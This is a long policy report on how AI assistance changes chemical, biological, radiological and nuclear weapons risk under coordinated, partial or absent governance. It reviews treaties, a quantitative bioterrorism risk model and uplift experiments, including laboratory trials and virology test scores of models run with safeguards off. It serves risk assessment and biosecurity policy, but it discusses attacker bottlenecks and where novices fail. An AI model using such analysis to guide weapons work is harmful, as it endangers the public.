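# AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction: how the risk differs under coordinated, partial and absent governance

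## Four kinds of weapon and three kinds of governance

Governments usually use the term "weapons of mass destruction" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A chemical weapon poisons people. A biological weapon infects them, or uses a toxin that a living organism makes. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. International limits on some of these weapons go back at least to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left countries free to build them.

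AI comes into this because systems that help with legitimate science can help with weapons too. An example in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is a system that analyses biological data for a researcher and, in other hands, makes a harmful experiment easier to attempt. The usual word for such help is uplift: the increase in what a person or group can achieve with AI compared with the tools they already had. (Libraries and search engines are tools they already had, so uplift can be small even where a model's answers make alarming reading.)

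How much harm uplift causes depends partly on who enforces rules, and where. If one government restricts its own AI developers but a company abroad publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, a would-be attacker can use the foreign model instead. Anyone who estimates the risk therefore has to say which rules they are assuming.

### What separates the weapons

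Nuclear weapons do the most immediate damage. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year, and most warheads in service today are far more powerful. The harm does not reproduce itself, though fallout and smoke can carry it far from the target. These weapons have stayed rare because they need fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Drawing on a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop with weapons experts, many of whom advise governments, Bajema and Zarka (2025) concluded in *Revolution or Evolution* that this material is still the fundamental obstacle. Making it takes vast resources and infrastructure, and no AI system can supply it.

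Chemical attacks have killed far fewer people at a time. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 13, although the sect had money, premises and trained scientists. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed several thousand people in the town of Halabja, using aircraft to deliver the chemicals. Poison does not multiply after its release, so killing on a large scale takes large quantities, which are hard to obtain, dangerous to handle and tend to attract attention.

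Biological weapons vary enormously in how many people they could kill. In 2001, letters carrying bacterial spores killed five people in the United States, but the disease they caused does not normally pass from person to person. With a contagious disease, the death toll depends much less on how much of the agent the attacker made than on how the disease spreads and how well health systems respond. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which was natural, killed tens of millions. *Biological Weapons*, a page from UNRCPD, a United Nations disarmament centre, notes that a contagious disease would not stop at borders. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved. That seems plainly wrong for a pandemic, though it may fit a chemical attack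 on a single building.

Skill has been the main limit on biological weapons, which need no rare metal or huge industrial plant. Tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, has been especially limiting. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that growing living organisms and keeping them effective remained hard with or without AI. Nobody can aim an epidemic or call it back, which ought to deter any attacker with a population of its own to protect.

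Radiological weapons are the least lethal of the four, and nobody has yet caused mass deaths with one. The closest precedent is an accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, when people opened an abandoned medical device and spread its contents. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities had to screen over 100,000. A deliberate release would probably also cause few deaths, a great deal of fear, and an expensive clean-up. The obstacle is again obtaining the material, but radioactive material has many civilian uses and is much more common than fissile material.

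Some of these limits will last longer than others. Better language models do not make plutonium easier to obtain. The need for skill is less likely to last, and Bajema and Zarka acknowledged in September 2025 that AI combined with robotics could take over more of the hands-on work.

### Who might use them

An individual or small group here means anyone from a lone attacker to a handful of people with no institution behind them. They have little skill, equipment, money or time. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that AI would help them much, although in theory they have the most to gain from a patient expert adviser. Many said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

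Organised groups have funds, premises and a division of labour, and can recruit specialists. Aum Shinrikyo is the standard case. States have all of that together with armies, secrecy laws and official laboratories, and an advanced state can train its own AI models on classified data, which no terrorist can do. Bajema and Zarka's experts expected capable states to benefit most from AI in weapons work. (Bajema and Zarka keep "uplift" for help to novices and call help to the already skilled "raising the ceiling". Here uplift covers both.)

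They mainly criticize the literature for counting capabilities and overlooking intent. Very few groups have seriously pursued these weapons, even though the relevant information has become easier to find over three decades. Violent groups tend to use methods they know, and conventional weapons are easier to get and control. The criticism is reasonable and history supports it, but success was unlikely for almost everyone during that period, and some people may never have formed the intent because the project looked hopeless. If AI makes it look less hopeless, intent could rise along with capability, though we can't tell from the past record by how much.

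The kind of actor also determines which rules matter. Police and courts can deal with a lone attacker, but a government running a secret programme controls the police and courts, so only other governments can hold it to any rules.

### Four tests for a regime

In this report, a regime is one of three kinds of governance: coordinated, partial or absent. Four tests distinguish them. These working definitions have no standing in treaty law.

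| Test | Coordinated | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all states and suppliers with the relevant capability | Some of them, while others with similar capability stay outside | Nobody, or parties to rules that exist only on paper |
| What the rules cover | The same dangerous activities everywhere | Activities within the participants' reach | Nothing binding, or a ban without any means of applying it |
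| Who checks compliance | Inspectors or auditors with real access | Authorities inside the participating countries | Nobody |
| What follows a breach | Costs large and likely enough to deter | Penalties for participants only | Nothing predictable |

The column for absent governance includes treaties that almost every country has signed but whose compliance no one checks, because a state that cheats on such a treaty meets much the same obstacles as it would with no ban at all. This definition probably understates what these treaties achieve, since cheating still breaks a norm, and norms have some effect.

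Real arrangements seldom pass or fail all four tests together, and the three main treaties show how far apart the weapons are.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with more than 190 parties, comes closest to coordinated governance. It bans any toxic chemical intended for hostile use, including undiscovered ones, so it would cover a compound designed by an AI system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), states declare their relevant sites, inspectors visit them regularly, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of another, and the organisation investigates alleged use. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

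The word "declared" matters because Syria joined in 2013 but held back part of its arsenal. In August 2026, OPCW teams were still confirming the destruction of 42 undeclared Syrian bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The convention does worst on the test of what follows a breach. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the convention has few means of enforcement and that some members would not confront Russia (FDD, 2021). Punishment therefore tends to come from single governments. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over two chemical attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

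The Biological Weapons Convention is older than its chemical counterpart and provides much less oversight. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties, which undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons or help anyone else do so. The treaty's membership and coverage are about as broad as those of the chemical convention, but it has no inspectors. A small support unit in Geneva helps with administration. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. Only Russia has lodged such a complaint, in 2022, when it made baseless allegations of weapons work in Ukraine.

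António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a meeting of the parties on 7 December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He was addressing a working group that has been in discussions for four years and hopes to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification" among the subjects under discussion, which falls short of a plan to create an inspectorate.

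By the four tests, international governance is therefore absent for state biological weapons and largely coordinated for chemical weapons. For individuals, governance of biological weapons is partial. Each party to the biological convention must prohibit the weapons on its own territory, but not every government has passed and enforced the necessary laws. Where a government has, a lone attacker faces real checks and penalties.

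The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to confirm that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which predates the treaty and originally promoted civilian nuclear technology, applies these safeguards. In 2024 it did so in 190 states and carried out over 3,000 verification activities in the field.

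Under a basic agreement, inspectors can usually conclude only that the material a state declared is still in peaceful use. To draw conclusions about undeclared material, they need the extra information and access provided by a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. The EU (2026) treats the two agreements together as the current standard for verification. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities. Verification depends on access. In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and visits it could not rule out the diversion of declared material.

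India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it. So the nuclear regime is close to coordinated for civilian material in most countries and partial for the weapons themselves. Members also disagree about how the regime should develop. The May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional issue.

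Radiological weapons have no dedicated treaty. The IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources is voluntary, so control of those sources depends mostly on national licensing.

With AI-enabled weapons, governments can regulate the AI models as well as the weapons. An AI model that could be misused to make a chemical weapon might be under no effective rules even where the ingredients are strictly controlled. Any reference to "coordinated governance" therefore needs to specify what the coordination covers.

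### Why one number is not enough

A single score for each regime, such as expected deaths per year, can hide large differences in risk, as two invented regimes show. In the first, each year carries a 50 per cent chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people. In the second, the only risk is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills ten million. Expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, so both regimes have 1,000 expected deaths a year (0.5 × 2,000 and 0.0001 × 10,000,000).

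Most people would prefer one to the other. Over a century, frequent attacks would kill about 100,000 people in about 50 incidents, but no single year could threaten a civilisation. The rare epidemic would have a 99 per cent chance of causing no deaths in that century and a 1 per cent chance of causing at least ten million. Worse, there is a 99 per cent chance that anyone judging the two regimes by their records would call the rare-epidemic regime perfectly safe.

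Comparing these risks requires a distribution of harm, which gives the probability that a year brings at least x deaths, for any number x. At 1,000 deaths, that probability is 50 per cent for the frequent attacks and 0.01 per cent for the epidemic. At one million, it falls to zero for the attacks but stays at 0.01 per cent for the epidemic. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example of what makes a risk catastrophic, and only the epidemic reaches that level. Statisticians say that a distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large outcomes make up much of the expected harm. Contagious biological weapons and nuclear war are the obvious candidates for this kind of risk. Chemical and radiological attacks by small groups mostly add to the probability of lower death tolls.

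Two questions follow. How risky is each regime? The answer is a conditional risk: the probability of a given harm if that regime holds. And how likely is each regime? That is a regime probability, and it needs a stated period, because governments change their minds and a large attack might itself push them into an agreement. For any level of harm, the overall probability is a sum over the three regimes:

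P(harm) = P(coordinated) × P(harm if coordinated) + P(partial) × P(harm if partial) + P(absent) × P(harm if absent)

The total risk alone doesn't show how much better governance would reduce it. Two analysts could both put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and assume, for simplicity, that all of it comes from absent governance. One thinks absent governance is 10 per cent likely and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk. The other thinks it is 50 per cent likely and carries a 0.2 per cent yearly risk. A treaty that moved ten percentage points of probability from absent to coordinated governance would remove all of the risk by the first analyst's figures, but only a fifth of it by the second's.

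## How the yearly risk of an attack is calculated

Risk analysts usually begin with a list of scenarios, each with a probability and the harm it would cause. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) writes each entry as a triplet (S, P, C), for scenario, probability and consequence, and pairs every scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. AI adds to the risk if P × C is higher in that version. Expected deaths are the sum of P × C over the whole list.

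Most scenarios have several steps that must all go right for the attacker, so P is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Walsh illustrated this with data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote plans for five stages of a biological attack, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as chances of success and assumed 100,000 deaths if every stage succeeded, which gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. These figures shouldn't be taken as estimates, because a good score for a written plan isn't a chance of carrying it out, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The example does show how quickly improvements compound, because an average improvement of about 28 per cent at each of five steps more than triples the expected deaths.

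### A model with six factors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a much fuller calculation for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. It covers a single scenario, in which a lone attacker makes a known contagious virus and starts an epidemic. "Lone" allows for up to five people, provided no group or state directs them, and an epidemic has to kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The expected deaths per year are:

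people × share able to make the virus × share who get through × share who try in a year × share of releases that become epidemics × deaths per epidemic

Because people differ enormously in skill, Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three types of people: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else, counting only those who could afford the equipment.

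The estimated share of people able to make the virus assumes that they have a working laboratory and that the police don't interfere. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses. The share also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and 7 per cent after twelve, so most of the predicted successes come from the few who keep going. AI would have to help people early on to make much difference, because most of them would soon give up.

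The share who succeed excludes able people who fail because a supplier turns them down, the police notice or the release goes wrong. The share who try counts only people who spend at least a month of a given year on the project. Righetti expects about one release in five to become an epidemic, since the attacker might pick a virus that spreads poorly among people, or health services might contain it. The estimated death toll is based on the record of natural epidemics.

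Righetti then asks what would follow if AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus within three months. In the second, AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in 2023. Passing the first test raises the share able to make the virus. Righetti also doubles the share of non-specialists who try, since better odds may attract more people. The share who get through stays the same, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning is roughly offset by the less gifted people it would bring to this stage.

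| Factor | Without the AI capabilities | With them | Can governance move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (biology doctorates / science graduates / others) | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | No |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% / 1% / 0.05% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Yes, through rules on AI models |
| Share who get through | 65% / 26% / 26% | Same | Yes, through policing and controls on materials |
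| Share who try in a year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Indirectly, through deterrence and how feasible an attack looks |
| Share of releases that become epidemics | 20% | 20% | Partly, through outbreak control and care with hazardous research |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Partly, through vaccines and health care |

The third row is easy to get backwards. In the summary of Righetti's report it carries the label "would still be caught or stopped" and the figures 67, 33 and 33 per cent, which would mean that trained biologists fail at this stage twice as often as amateurs. In the body, Righetti defines the same factor as the share who overcome the practical obstacles, and the table there has 65, 26 and 26 per cent. (The surrounding text mentions 50 per cent for non-specialists, and the summary also doubles the laboratory figure for "others" to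 0.1 per cent, so the report could have done with another proofread.)

The totals show which reading is right. If the row is the share who get through, the body's figures yield about 98,000 capable people without the AI capabilities and 1.1 million with them, close to Righetti's own 89,000 and 981,000. If it is the share who fail, they yield about 230,000 and 3.1 million. On the first reading, multiplying through gives:

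| Type of attacker | Capable people, without | Capable people, with | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without | Yearly chance of an epidemic, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.005% | 0.21% |
| Total | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | 0.15% | 1.13% |

Righetti's published results are very close. They give a yearly risk of 0.15 per cent without the AI capabilities (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) and about 1.0 per cent with them (0.15 to 13), or one such epidemic in roughly 700 years compared with one in a century. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) without the capabilities to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) with them.

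Without the AI capabilities, trained biologists account for about three quarters of the yearly risk of an attack. With the capabilities, science graduates account for three fifths and trained biologists for a fifth. Most of the increase in risk comes from people who could hardly have carried out an attack without AI.

These risks are conditional on Righetti's assumptions that nobody adds further safeguards to the AI systems and that synthesis screening (sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA checking who is ordering and what) stays voluntary and uneven. The calculation would need other inputs under different rules.

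Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent without the AI capabilities (0.01 to 1) and 0.6 per cent with them (0.1 to 3.3). The corresponding medians for deaths were 2,000 (100 to 68,000) and 8,000 (550 to 250,000), an increase half the size of Righetti's. The six experts alone estimated a smaller increase, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers before they produced their own, which weakens the support that the rough agreement provides. Even so, some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

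### From ranges to a result

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation. Righetti gave each factor a spread of plausible values instead of a single one. For example, the share of science graduates able to make a virus has a best guess of 1 per cent and a spread of 0.1 to 4 per cent. The computer picks a random value from each spread, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest 5 per cent and the highest 5 per cent of results.

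Multiplying the reported 1.05 per cent chance of an epidemic by the reported 2.5 million deaths gives 26,250 deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 14,000.

The reason is that 2.5 million is a mean and the other two figures are medians. Righetti uses a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths and generally assumes a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. The median of such a distribution is the midpoint on that scale, here 1 million deaths. A few enormous epidemics raise the mean to about 2.7 million. Dividing the published medians (14,000 by 1.05 per cent) gives a typical epidemic of about 1.3 million deaths, much closer to the median than to the mean.

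The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of 100,000 estimates of expected deaths. Expected deaths are strictly a mean, so a government that believes the ranges should average those estimates instead. If the estimates are also roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI capabilities and 58,000 with them. The added harm would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with the report's headline figure of 12,000.

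That larger figure depends heavily on the most extreme epidemics, about which little is known. Righetti warned the reviewers that a lognormal curve can give too much weight to very large epidemics, and showed that capping the death toll at 10 million cuts the mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. Averages from historical data are also sensitive to the largest epidemics. Most of the sources put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out those that kill over 100 million lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

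The tail also explains an odd result in Righetti's third scenario, where AI or other tools also help an attacker find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but the median for deaths rises sharply to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse.

### What a control is worth

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them for everybody halves the risk. On the figures above, if better policing and supplier checks halved the share who get through, the yearly risk would fall by about 0.08 percentage points without the AI capabilities and 0.56 points with them. The same control removes about seven times as much risk once AI has made more people capable. A government that expects its rules on AI models to fail therefore has more reason to spend money on the other controls.

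A rule that binds half the suppliers may reduce the share of attackers who get through by much less than half, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another.

Critics have long said that calculations of this kind fail to consider terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can look at the defences and choose the weakest. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a committee of outside scientists found this fault in the US Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of bioterrorism risk, completed in 2006. The committee's report, from the National Academies, called the department's method for estimating the probabilities of terrorists' decisions incomplete, and suggested exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to win.

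The same complaint applies to Righetti's model, which uses a fixed number for the share of attackers who get through, when that share should depend on where the gaps in defences are. This matters little for a single estimate under today's rules but a great deal for a comparison between regimes, because partial governance is the regime that leaves gaps next to strong defences.

Bajema and Zarka criticize risk assessments for neglecting intent, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) had already made the same criticism of earlier assessments. It applies less to Righetti's model, which includes intent as the share who attempt an attack, though that share is hard to estimate.

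### How far to trust the inputs

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, so Righetti estimated the share of people who try from related cases. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and at least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Spread over about 21 million science graduates and 30 years, that comes to one attempt per 100 million people per year. The model uses three times that rate for science graduates.

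In an appendix to the same report, Righetti's best guess is that a given person has a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously trying in a given year, about 30 times lower than the rate in the model. Part of the gap may come from an error in the main text. Righetti uses plots to assassinate US presidents as a comparison, and the main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, while the appendix gives one. The appendix is right, because the 32 plots were spread over about 14 billion person-years (175 million adults over nearly 80 years).

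If the rates for science graduates and others were 30 times lower and nothing else changed, the AI capabilities would raise the yearly risk from 0.12 to 0.26 per cent, roughly doubling it, compared with a sevenfold rise in the published figures. The rise would be smaller because trained biologists, whom AI helps least, would still account for most of the total.

The estimate could just as easily be too low, because police don't publicise every plot they stop and plotters who give up leave no record. For one toxin, public sources show about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is more than ten a year, 30 times the rate in public sources. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and an average over several decades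 would have predicted neither level.

The calculation also assumes that AI makes more people attempt an attack. Without that assumption, the rebuilt total with the AI capabilities would be about 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.13, so nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motivation. One reviewer considered making the same adjustment but decided that it was too speculative. The guess is still reasonable, and capability and intent reinforce each other in the model. Median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

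Multiplying the average chance of success at each stage can underestimate the risk, because people who succeed at the laboratory work are probably unusually able and determined, and so should do better than average at the next stage. Small underestimates at several stages compound into a large one. Righetti raised the share who get through for this reason. One unconvinced reviewer pointed out that a good scientist may be terrible at secrecy, and another found the two stages too intertwined to separate.

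Better data would narrow some of these ranges. Analysts of cyberattacks have much more to work with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also multiplies uncertain factors in a Monte Carlo simulation, but sets its starting values from threat intelligence and past cases as well as expert review. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) draws the same contrast and concludes that estimates of uplift in biology have to come mainly from expert judgement. It recommends panels that include specialists in weapons and in defence, because people who know what an AI model can do may not know where an attack would fail.

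Trials of AI assistance could replace some of the opinion used to estimate laboratory skill. But experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that uplift is hard to measure rigorously because biological data are variable and tacit knowledge plays a role. Laboratory trials also cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

### What the lone attacker leaves out

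In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on the scenario of a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and explosives. Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. The steps in making a chemical weapon differ from those in making a virus, so an AI model judged safe in a test on viruses may still help someone make other weapons. They also worry that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that a warning system built only for pandemics would miss the rehearsal.

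The model excludes organised groups like Aum Shinrikyo, state programmes and diseases that don't spread between people, and Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk. It focuses on lone attackers because they have the most to gain from AI, and on contagious diseases because contagion is the only plausible way for so few people to kill so many. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Without contagion, reaching even 1,000 expected deaths a year would take ten attacks a year that each killed 100 people.

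That is a good reason to model this scenario first, but others need modelling too. (GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page also features work on AI and bomb plots.) The same six factors would work for a chemical attack by a small group, with new numbers and without the contagion step. They wouldn't work for states. At most a few dozen governments could run a serious programme, and each would decide for its own reasons, so it makes little sense to estimate how many per million would try each year. Each government needs its own entry in the list of scenarios.

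Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, thinks even the broader worry is overdone. He argues that an angry loner can buy a rifle instead, that states with biological programmes already have agents that work, and that those who warn of terrorist groups seeking biological weapons rarely name one. He also cites a 2005 treatise by Milton Leitenberg, which criticised bioterrorism studies for spurious statistics and unknowable predictions.

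### The case for using numbers anyway

Mauroni asks "What are the risk probabilities?" and offers none, but he does call a future pandemic "much more probable" than a high-tech attack. Righetti's estimates are consistent with this, though one writer sounds alarmed and the other dismissive. In notes for the reviewers, Righetti puts the chance of a pandemic that kills about 100,000 people at 5 per cent a year. That is over 30 times the estimated risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic without the AI capabilities, and five times the risk with them.

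A company that releases a model has decided that the danger is tolerable, even if no one has estimated it. A written estimate lets others find the step they dispute. For example, Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life. At $3 million per life, which Righetti considers defensible for the whole world, the same deaths come to $36 billion. A reader can reject either value per life and still use the estimate of deaths.

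Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. Nobody knows whether a typical epidemic of this kind would kill 1 million people or 3 million, but the number is the same with and without the AI capabilities, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two totals. The share of releases that become epidemics cancels out for the same reason. An error in the estimated share of people who attempt an attack also cancels out if the estimate is wrong by the same factor for everyone. If it is wrong mainly for amateurs, the error remains, and the sevenfold rise can shrink to a doubling. Someone comparing two regimes can therefore use a poor estimate of how deadly an epidemic would be, but needs to know who would attempt an attack and how much AI would help them.

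## What AI assistance adds for each kind of weapon

AI can add to the danger in two ways. A general-purpose language model can explain known science to untrained people, so more people can do what trained people could already do. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or organisms, and it may let an expert make something no expert could make before. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, suggest that language models mostly spread existing abilities, while design tools have more effect on how bad the worst attack could be. In terms of Righetti's model, language models raise the share of people able to make a virus, and design tools raise the deaths per epidemic. Nearly all the controlled experiments so far have tested language models, mostly on novices.

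### Written plans and written tests

The early experiments asked people to plan an attack on paper. In the best known, published in 2024 by the US research institute RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. But the models dated from summer 2023, and with only 15 teams the study could detect only a very large effect. It is now mainly of historical interest, as is OpenAI's experiment with 100 people, which also found no significant difference.

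More recent written tests have had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of hard biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

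The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The figure of 4.16 compares novices with novices, so it avoids this problem. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so many participants evidently weren't making full use of the models.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and ask what explains it or what to do. SecureBio wrote them to be hard to answer from a web search. A person or model scores only by picking out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

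In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of those experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The top scores are now higher. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of about 61 per cent, nearly three times the expert average. The model scored only about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than it on two other biology tests.

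The 61 per cent score comes from a version of the model with some safeguards off and excludes any question the model refused. It measures what the model knows, which is more than an ordinary user could get out of it. Scores from different companies also may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another recent model, covers only the questions without pictures and omits 172 of 279. It also cautions that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

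### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether this knowledge carries over to practical work comes from a study by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, as well as the internet. The other 76 used the internet alone. Participants received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot.

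The participants had five tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure.

There were signs that AI helped with individual tasks. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five. In growing human cells, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis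 only after seeing how few people had finished.

Because so few participants finished, the trial was much less sensitive than planned. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Outside experts and superforecasters gave lower forecasts, of 12 and 27 per cent, but these were still far too high. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out moderate help from AI.

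The trial does provide evidence against AI helping a great deal. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, would see it as a warning sign if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus within three months. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in this trial runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold, at least for students working for two months.

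AI helped so little partly because the models often gave bad advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Many people had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which involved choosing and joining pieces of DNA.

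Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 12 succeeded. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people in a position to succeed, of whom 12 (41 per cent) did. The original analysis made poor manual skill seem to be the problem because it counted 56 of the 60 as having ordered the right materials, but many had ordered wrong pieces as well.

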